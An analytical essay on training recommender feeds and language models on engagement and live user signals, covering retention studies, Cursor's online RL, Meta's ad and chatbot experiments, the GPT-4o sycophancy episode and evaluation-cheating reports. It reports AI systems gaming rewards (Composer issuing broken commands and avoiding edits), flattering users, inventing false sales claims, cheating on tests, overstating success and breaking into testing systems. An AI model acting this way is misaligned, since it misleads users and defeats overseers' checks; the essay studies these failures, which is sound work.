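Engagement ranking retains users very well. Cunningham estimates that, over the long term, it typically produces 1% to 9% more daily users and 10% to 99% more time spent than a chronological feed. Twitter kept about 1% of its users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and a 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues reports that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

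These numbers partly reflect a better product. Twitter's chronological group saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users did, and the users surveyed by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, except the political ones. But retention rises whether people return because they value the feed or out of habit, and self-control problems may account for a large share of social media use.

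The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues can show when retention is a good target. Take the earlier user who wants five items per session, and suppose that the value of their time (W) varies evenly between 0 and 2 from one day to the next, instead of always being 1. The reflective self opens the app only on days when it expects the session to be worthwhile. The model then gives these results for two feeds:

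| | No moreish content (p = 0) | Very moreish content (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the user opens the app | 100% | 54% |
| Items viewed per session | 5 | 14 |
| Items viewed per day, on average | 5 | 7.5 |
| Net value to the user per day, on average | 10 | 4 |

A company that counts items viewed would choose the moreish feed, while one that counts daily visits would choose the feed that is better for the user. This is an advantage of optimizing for retention, but it holds only if the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If the user opens it every morning without thinking, both feeds get a visit every day, and counting daily visits no longer leads the company to choose the better one.

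Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check for this kind of problem rather than as a target to optimize. A platform could ask people how much they got out of a session, then see whether changes that increase use also improve their answers. The same check would work for changes that increase retention.

Some recommenders are designed to build habits directly. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system at Spotify that scores a podcast, album or playlist by combining predictions of whether the listener will briefly try it and how strong a listening habit they will form, which the paper calls "stickiness". The researchers hypothesize that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by starting such habits. This is plausible for a podcast that someone looks forward to every week. But a measure of how often people listen would give the same score to a podcast they play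 every week because they haven't got round to finding a better one.

### "Bad for the world", but good for visits

In a 2020 Facebook experiment, users' opinions of posts conflicted with how often they came back. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached a lot of people. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad.

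Users then saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and this motivated the team to try something else. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

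A spokesman replied that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who talked to the reporters had no decision-making authority. The statement about time spent doesn't quite address the story, since the summary was about visits.

Facebook may have given up too early. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos also looked bad at first, and Roose and colleagues don't report how long Facebook's first test ran or how far visits fell. If visits would have recovered after three months, a longer horizon would have led Facebook to keep the stronger version.

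But there is good reason to doubt that they would have, because the question was about the world, and people can enjoy a post they think is bad for everyone else. Someone who enjoys reading a false rumour may keep visiting for years, even if the rumour makes their neighbours hate each other. Retention measures what the platform does for its users, so it misses harm to anyone else, however long the company waits.

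Facebook didn't always put usage first. According to a press report that Techdirt describes, its 2021 change to political ranking reduced usage, and managers apparently considered this worthwhile if there was less anger and disinformation. The Washington Times reports that an internal analysis later found that demoting such content heavily had a "high and inefficient cost". The conflict between usage and other goals may also often be small. In Stray and colleagues' experiments around the 2024 election, rankings that slightly reduced polarization changed time on each platform by less than half a minute a day.

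### Retention is too rare to learn from

Even a company that cared only about retention would struggle to train a ranking model on it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain the difficulty at Pinterest, where people browse and save images. In principle, the reward for a recommendation is 1 if the user comes back within a certain time and 0 otherwise. But this reward is sparse and arrives late, and it's hard to tell which of the many images someone saw brought them back.

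Suppose that showing someone a particular post raises the chance that they return tomorrow from 80% to 80.01%. An experiment would need about 250 million people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this effect. Detecting an increase in a post's click rate from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 people per group.

Teams therefore look for an earlier signal that predicts whether people return. Wang and colleagues studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict this change from a single day's behaviour. Given one user who made the change and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time.

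Some signals predicted either more or less later activity, depending on how the researchers adjusted them. When a user clicked on more images than usual, this predicted more activity later, but after the researchers accounted for how many images the user had seen, more clicks predicted less activity. Saving images and exploring chains of related images predicted more activity either way. Participants at the workshop had also found that actions requiring effort, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention.

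Wang and colleagues connect these findings: deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster return, and faster return to retention. People whose sessions lasted over 20 minutes typically came back about 2.7 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), another Pinterest paper, reports that people who go back sooner to things they saved are active on more days in the following month, but notes that this may be because active people go back sooner.

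The search for a measure of long-term value led back to session length, which in the two-selves model can rise while the user gets less out of each visit.

Pinterest's experiments also show how a substitute can fail. The team added a penalty for images that users were likely to open and close almost immediately. At first, the penalty counted any image that users closed within a second without doing anything else afterwards. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among less active users. The penalty had also moved activity from other parts of Pinterest to the home feed.

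The team found that a quick look meant different things for different users, and lowered the threshold to half a second for the less active ones. In a month-long test, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16% and total time spent rose by 0.35%. The numbers of daily and weekly users also trended upward for both groups.

Another of the rewards gave double weight to training examples in which someone engaged with content outside their established interests. Time spent rose by 0.15%, so Pinterest gained by broadening people's tastes rather than narrowing them.

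The home feed experiments lasted three to four weeks. That's longer than a typical launch test, but YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos still looked like a mistake after three weeks. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on "long-term user value" in online shopping, uses an even shorter period, counting clicks and sales over one to four days.

### Asking people whether they will return

A platform can also ask users directly. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, tested a question about how likely users are to come back to a large social media platform for similar posts. The researchers collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries, along with answers from other users on whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

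A model based on a user's past activity predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%. Adding whether the video had been worth the user's time made no significant difference.

That is some evidence against the optimistic argument. If people return to what serves them, those who found a video worth their time should be more likely to come back. One video may have too little effect on whether people return for this to show up, but the new question was also about one video. People who open an app every day know that they do, so some may have answered "very likely" because of their habits rather than the video. The model's data on past activity should have accounted for part of this, but probably not all.

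The researchers trained a second model to predict the answers, then used it to promote videos with a high predicted chance of a "likely" answer and demote those with a low one. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra visits for every 10,000 (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Complaints fell by a much larger proportion, with presses of "not interested" down 2.6% and reported content down 1.4%.

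Bakhshi and colleagues described the question in a 2025 preprint as a way to capture users' longer-term intentions. In the published version, they claim only that it predicts whether users return the next day, and they say the results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

### Whose goal did the outer loop serve?

In almost all of these cases, the company judged the change by a measure of its own success, such as visits, watch time or clicks on ads. Users' opinions mattered as a way to improve that measure. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), for example, describes the aim of its survey-based ranking as a feed that feels tailored to each user and "encourages repeat visits". Managers also have reasons to watch these numbers that have little to do with users' welfare. Cunningham notes that the number of active users is the only non-financial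 figure most publicly traded platforms report in their quarterly earnings.

Optimizing an objective more effectively doesn't change whose interests the objective serves. The system in *DCEO* adjusts its ranking weights to maximize whatever objective the company chooses. When the objective was clicks over four days, it put 99.9% of the weight on predicted clicks. When the objective was the value of sales over four days, it put about 40% on predicted clicks and most of the rest on predicted purchases. Neither objective measures whether customers were happy with what they bought, except to the extent that unhappy customers buy less within four days.

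Optimizing for long-term retention helped users when they could tell that something was bad and would eventually respond to it, as with clickbait and ads. It gave companies much less reason to address habits that users regretted or harm to other people. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the outer loop is supposed to maximize the user's feedback, not retention. The two goals would conflict in their example of a language tutor, since a pupil who passes the exam may have no reason to keep paying for lessons.

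## What happened when language models were trained on live user signals?

Training can adapt every sentence a language model writes to whatever earns reward, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. Meta, OpenAI and the software company Cursor have trained language models on signals from real use, including ad clicks, thumbs-up ratings, heart emojis and accepted lines of code. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of whether Silver and Sutton's agents would repeat the history of feeds.

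All three companies improved the user signal they trained on. Side effects were mild when people could judge what they were reacting to, such as a suggested line of code, and worse when their reactions mostly reflected how an answer made them feel. The companies tested their own products and chose what to publish, so failures are probably underrepresented.

### Code suggestions that people accept

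Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these choices. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of training data.

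In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size, which presumably makes it harder to collect points by suggesting obvious closing brackets.

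Cursor's training method belongs to the same family as REINFORCE, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues used at YouTube. They had to correct for data from older recommenders. Cursor mostly avoids this problem by releasing each new version to users and collecting their reactions to it before training the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions takes one and a half to two hours.

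The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30 of them. The new one makes 79 and users still accept about 30, so the number they don't accept falls from 70 to about 49. A reward for acceptances alone might not have produced this improvement, because it would not have discouraged suggestions that users were unlikely to accept.

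Programmers can also read a suggestion before accepting it, so their choice is fairly well informed. Accepted code may still contain a bug that turns up a week later, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report only how many suggestions the model makes and how often users accept them.

### An agent that learned to avoid bad marks

Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Cursor published on March 26, 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

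1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights accordingly.
3. It runs the new version through a set of coding tests to check that nothing has got significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

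In a live comparison, this training raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. An edit's survival is a better signal than its acceptance because the user has had time to find out if the edit works.

Composer also learned two ways of avoiding a low reward without doing better work. The first was to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor's system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid command. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and a hard task has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task scores −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken command. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

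In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But for reasons the post doesn't explain, editing never came to score higher than asking under this reward, and Composer would have ended up editing far less. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

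Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing, and this works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But a user who has asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer does nothing, so the same rule created a loophole there. It would be hard to predict this difference from the formula alone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits more likely but also harder to get away with, because users trying to get work done will notice. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but in both exploits the reward didn't capture what users wanted. The broken-command exploit worked because the system discarded the examples in which a user might have been annoyed. According to the post, monitoring caught the missing edits. The post doesn't mention complaints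 from users.

Most users now react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for longer and hear from the user every few hours or less often. Users would then be judging finished pieces of work, which would make their feedback more meaningful, but there would be less of it, and an agent could cause more harm through a bad habit before it was corrected. Other developers are building similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, for example, describes a component that takes in users' acceptances and rejections and sends updated weights back to a live agent.

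### Ads that get more clicks

In Cursor's case, the person giving the signal is also the customer, whereas in advertising the person who clicks is not the one who pays. Meta offers advertisers a tool that generates several rewrites of their ad text, and the advertiser picks which ones to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes training the tool's model to write text that people click on.

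The researchers had unusually clean data because advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. They paired these texts and trained a reward model to predict which of the two got the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). They then trained the ad-writing model to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Another penalty discouraged long texts, because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

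For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to this model, AdLlama, or to one trained only to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked its suggestions.

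This is largely a success by advertisers' standards. Advertisers want sales, but the researchers used clicks because sales are too rare to learn from, and a text that attracts curious people who don't buy anything would also raise the click-through rate. The experiment also compared two groups of advertisers who were competing for the same users' attention, so some of the additional clicks may have been taken from advertisers in the other group.

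It is less clear whether the training helped the people who saw the ads. The main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether the ads were accurate or whether people were glad they had clicked. Google's long-term studies found that people learn to ignore ads after seeing bad ones. A test that randomizes advertisers isn't designed to detect that effect, because each user would have seen ads from both groups.

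Two features of the system limited how far it could go wrong. First, an advertiser had to approve each text before it ran. Advertisers can profit from exaggeration, but they know what they are selling and have a reputation to protect. Second, the model was trained only once, on past data, so it could not learn from the results of its own ads how much exaggeration would be rewarded. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated training on live results as a next step, because it could find formats that no human has tried. It would also give the model many more opportunities to find flaws in the reward.

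### A chatbot trained to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the chatbot to earn more hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts predicted retention slightly better. Users whose rate of giving hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds.

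Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict hearts from a million past conversations, much as platforms predict the survey answers that most users don't give. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one. The researchers scored answers for helpfulness on some prompts, for safety on others and for predicted hearts on the rest. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

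Meta tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +18% | +33% |
| Actual hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

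A proxy like this can fail if predicted hearts stop tracking actual hearts, or if actual hearts stop tracking what is good for the user. The predictions tracked actual hearts reasonably well. They were too optimistic but ranked the versions correctly. Across ten earlier versions that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95.

The second link was the problem. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on experts' judgements, fell by 0.25. If that score is on the usual scale for such models, experts would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. The gains in hearts were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones,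 so they thought it was useful only for tone.

The chatbot version with the highest weight on hearts overused farewells. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so farewells were twice as likely as other messages to have received one. When one user typed gibberish, this version wished them a fantastic day and said "bye" again at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

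One would expect a system built to maximize engagement to do the opposite and keep the conversation going. Whether user feedback pushed the chatbot towards longer or shorter conversations depended on when people happen to press a particular button, because such feedback has no general tendency either way.

Farewells explain little of the gain in hearts, however. In a million responses, the most heavily trained version would get 280 more hearts than the original and say "bye" in about 20,800 more. If each of these extra goodbyes doubled the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart, they would add only about 21 hearts, or 7% of the gain. The rest presumably came from changes in tone, which are harder to count and less clearly a fault. A company that removed the goodbyes would get rid of the most embarrassing change but leave nearly all of the effect in place.

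The gain in hearts also looks smaller next to the retention figures that motivated training on them. An increase from 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million responses is 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, which a correlation can't establish, this increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The paper doesn't report how many users came back during the test.

Han and colleagues found the problem by reading responses and counting words. They addressed it by lowering the weight on hearts, since the version with a weight of 0.1 produced "bye" more often but not repetitively. They also suggest rewarding hearts only if the helpfulness score is high. This would stop hearts from making up for an unhelpful answer, as they can in a weighted sum, but the quality of the helpfulness score would matter more.

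### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

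OpenAI trains its models with many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

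An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. Training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a modest shift in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, and testing the changes separately won't reveal it.

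OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and the results looked good both in offline evaluations and in a live test on a small number of users. *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the launch and other decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the version that became the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the live tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it each day.

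The warnings came from people who talked to the model. A member of the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy that could have backed this up, although its guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company therefore had to weigh positive numbers against a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

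Fortune (2025) reported that users then flooded social media with examples of over-the-top praise. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update wasn't acceptable. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days from the start of the release.

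### Would a longer horizon have helped?

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week, with different remedies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which replaces one proxy with another. In the second explanation, OpenAI promises that people's concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even if the live tests look good, which gives someone the power to overrule the proxies.

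The reporting on return visits supports the second explanation. If people came back to the flattering version more often, daily retention was one of the misleading measures. A longer test might have reversed this result, as happened with tabloid videos at YouTube, because constant praise could become tiresome or lead people into bad decisions they later blame on the chatbot. But some people may keep enjoying the praise for years, and the first explanation doesn't include a way for OpenAI to measure long-term satisfaction.

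It's also possible that the live test and the complaints were both accurate. The users who complained in public were self-selected, and the average user may have preferred being told their ideas were brilliant. In that case, OpenAI withdrew something its users liked because it thought flattery was bad for them. YouTube had made a similar choice about flat-earth videos, which also satisfied the people who watched them.

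The rollback didn't remove the underlying problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The default model became noticeably less validating only with GPT-5 in August, more than four months after the March version came out. By this measure the correction took months, and the five-day figure covers only the most obvious part.

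Sycophancy may have had serious consequences during those months. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters collected these cases individually, so we can't use them to estimate how many crises would have happened anyway, and most can't be due to an update that lasted a few days. Still, the harm to some people may have been far greater than average ratings would reveal.

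OpenAI and researchers at MIT had also surveyed over 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though people who were already struggling may have used it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the safety researchers considered encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on users.

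When GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, OpenAI said it had mitigated the mental health problems and would make ChatGPT friendlier again. That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users can now choose among several personalities, and someone who picks a flattering one has at least made a choice, but the company again had a reason to want users to like ChatGPT.

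### What exposed the faults

| System | Signal | Gain | Side effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions | Accept rate +28% | None reported | – |
| Composer | Users' responses to its work | Lasting edits +2.3% | Broken commands, avoided edits | Monitoring, for the avoided edits |
| AdLlama | Clicks on ads | Click-through rate +6.7% | Overlong texts | Found and penalized during development |
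| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | +9.7% or +28% | Repeated goodbyes, less helpful answers | Staff reading responses, separate scores |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs ratings, among others | Not published | Flattery | Testers before launch, public complaints after it |

None of these side effects lowered the reward. An outer loop that tracked only the reward would have recorded an improvement each time. The companies found the faults because someone was checking something else, such as how often Composer edited code or what the chatbot was saying.

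In three of the cases, people could recognize the fault by reading the model's responses. A chatbot obviously shouldn't say goodbye to someone who has just said hello. Flattery is harder to recognize, because each compliment looks harmless and may be deserved. If a model had become slightly more likely to leave out bad news, reading a few hundred responses might not have revealed it, and neither Meta's heart predictor nor OpenAI's launch tests were built to detect it.

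Five days is very fast compared with the roughly three years it took to correct Facebook's angry reaction. OpenAI could simply restore an older model. Users' complaints also described the problem in plain language, much better than a drop in ratings would have. The fault embarrassed OpenAI in public, whereas most Facebook users never knew how much an angry emoji counted.

### Competing for simulated customers and voters

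Laboratory studies can push a model harder than a company would dare to with its own users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) suggests that competition makes language models deceptive. El and Zou had models compete for sales, votes and social media engagement. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated all of the audiences in the training by playing 20 people with different personalities.

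The researchers started with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. For each task, a model received a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article and wrote two messages. The simulated audience chose between them, and the researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

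The table shows results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. GPT-4o, a larger model, judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
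| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models also wrote more populist campaign messages and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

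The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger and more uniform than it was. The paper reports 14% more deceptive marketing for Llama, a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%. If each figure is based on one message for each of the 1,024 test products, that's about 3 more deceptive messages, which could easily be chance. The 189% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from about 17 messages to 49, is much less likely to be chance. But on the same task, Llama became more successful while producing less disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, although the detailed results show that the gain in votes was Llama's and the rise in disinformation was Qwen's.

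El and Zou checked one of their results with human participants, who preferred product descriptions by the trained version of Llama to those by the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The ability to persuade simulated customers carried over to real people. The check covered only the sales task and didn't test whether buyers would still be happy once the product arrived.

The simulated customers couldn't find that out, because they chose between two sales pitches without seeing the original product description. A real buyer of the watch case would discover what it was made of and might return it or leave a bad review. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the audience was prejudging the product, so the study is better evidence about the danger of rewarding promises than about that of rewarding results. Other laboratory studies have also found that models trained on people's approval can learn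 to mislead the people who rate them.

Real signals often have the same weakness. A company that rewards its sales agent immediately for each purchase will also reward sales won with false claims, such as the invented silicone, and won't find out until customers return the product. Votes are a worse signal, since voters can't vote a politician out for several years and may never learn which campaign claims were false. One could rerun the sales experiment with simulated buyers who see the actual product description after choosing and can then ask for a refund, which would count against the model. If false claims stopped increasing, the original increase would be due mainly to when the experiment measured success, and less to competition itself.

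## Which lessons carry over to agents rewarded by real-world measurements?

Like a feed, the experiential agents that Silver and Sutton propose would maximize numbers that stand in for what a person wants. But they would differ from feeds in at least seven ways. Some of these differences make the platforms' record too pessimistic a guide to such agents, and others make it too optimistic.

| Property | Typical feed | Proposed agent | As a guide, the platforms' record is |
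|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of signal to goal | Clicks and minutes | Heart rate, exam results | Too pessimistic |
| Whose goal the outer loop serves | Mostly the company's | The user's, on paper | Too pessimistic, if that holds in practice |
| Reward function | Much the same for everyone | One for each user | Too pessimistic about fit, too optimistic about spotting rare harm |
| Feedback | Surveys from many users | Perhaps one rating a week | Too optimistic |
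| Actions | Choosing the next item | Running code, making plans | Too optimistic |
| Planning horizon | One item to a few hours | Months or years | Too pessimistic about delayed costs, too optimistic about changing the user |
| Understanding of what the user meant | None | Some | Too pessimistic, if the understanding guides behaviour |

The best reason to expect better results from agents is that many grounded signals are closer to the goal than clicks are. But a signal that normally tracks the goal can stop tracking it once an agent optimizes for the signal. For example, beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, can lower resting heart rate without making the person taking them fitter. For some of the signals Silver and Sutton list, such as likes and visits, the evidence from recommender platforms applies almost directly.

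The outer loop is supposed to serve the user, but a company will probably run the agent and decide which feedback counts. OpenAI had a target for daily users while it was deciding how friendly ChatGPT should be, and a developer of agents could easily end up with a similar target.

Giving each person's fitness agent a separate, private reward function also means that nobody can build a business around it, as creators do around a platform's metric. But it makes rare harms hard to see. If a fault injures one user in 200, a company that pools the records of 100,000 users has 500 cases to examine, while each injured user has only their own, which looks like bad luck.

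### Can an agent act on the measurement itself?

A ranker can't edit its watch-time log, because it only chooses items. An agent that runs code may be able to change the records that determine its reward, and language models already do something similar when developers test them.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests.

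METR estimated how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. An outer loop that received only the scores would have counted cheating as success and used the highest estimate.

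*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model the institute tested on hacking exercises sometimes tried to cheat. When a setup mistake made one exercise impossible, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company.

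A model that understands instructions can tell that a shortcut defeats the purpose of a task, but so far this doesn't reliably stop it from taking the shortcut. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports reward hacking rates from 21% to 76% across seven agents, and prompts that stressed valid results didn't reliably lower them. In a test from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

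These results come from coding and hacking tests, many of which contain a tempting shortcut, and METR notes that the wording of a task can change the rate. We can't use them to predict how often a health agent would tamper with a sleep log. But the behaviour also occurs outside tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a study of real coding sessions in which nearly 2% of transcripts contained severe cases of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. In AISI's results, more capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which suggests that developers can influence the rate through training.

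Correcting the reward doesn't fix an environment that has too few constraints. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes this fault from a flawed reward, which developers generally have to revise. When the environment is at fault, they usually have to change the environment. Suppose a fitness agent can write to the step log. Any positive weight on steps then rewards it for adding false ones, and a weight of zero makes the step count useless. An outer loop that can only change weights can't fix this, but an engineer could by making the log read-only.

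### Thirteen weeks with a fitness agent

Take an agent whose reward depends on resting heart rate, sleep and steps. It makes 50 small decisions a day, such as when to suggest a walk, how long it should be and whether to send a reminder. Every Sunday, the user rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The agent finds that raising the target by 500 steps a day each week works well:

| Week | Decisions so far | Steps per day | Resting heart rate | Hours of sleep | Left shin | Rating |
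|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 7,000 | 70 | 6.8 | Fine | 4 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 9,000 | 67 | 7.0 | Fine | 5 |
| 9 | 3,150 | 11,000 | 64 | 7.2 | Sore after walks | 5 |
| 13 | 4,550 | 13,000 | 62 | 7.2 | Sore every morning, then fractured | 4 |
| 14 | 4,900 | 2,000 | 63 | 6.2 | In a boot | 1 |

The user rates the agent on Sunday morning and gets a stress fracture that afternoon. By then, the agent has made 4,550 decisions and received 13 ratings, all good. The ratings were honest, because the user felt fitter every week and didn't think a sore shin was worth mentioning.

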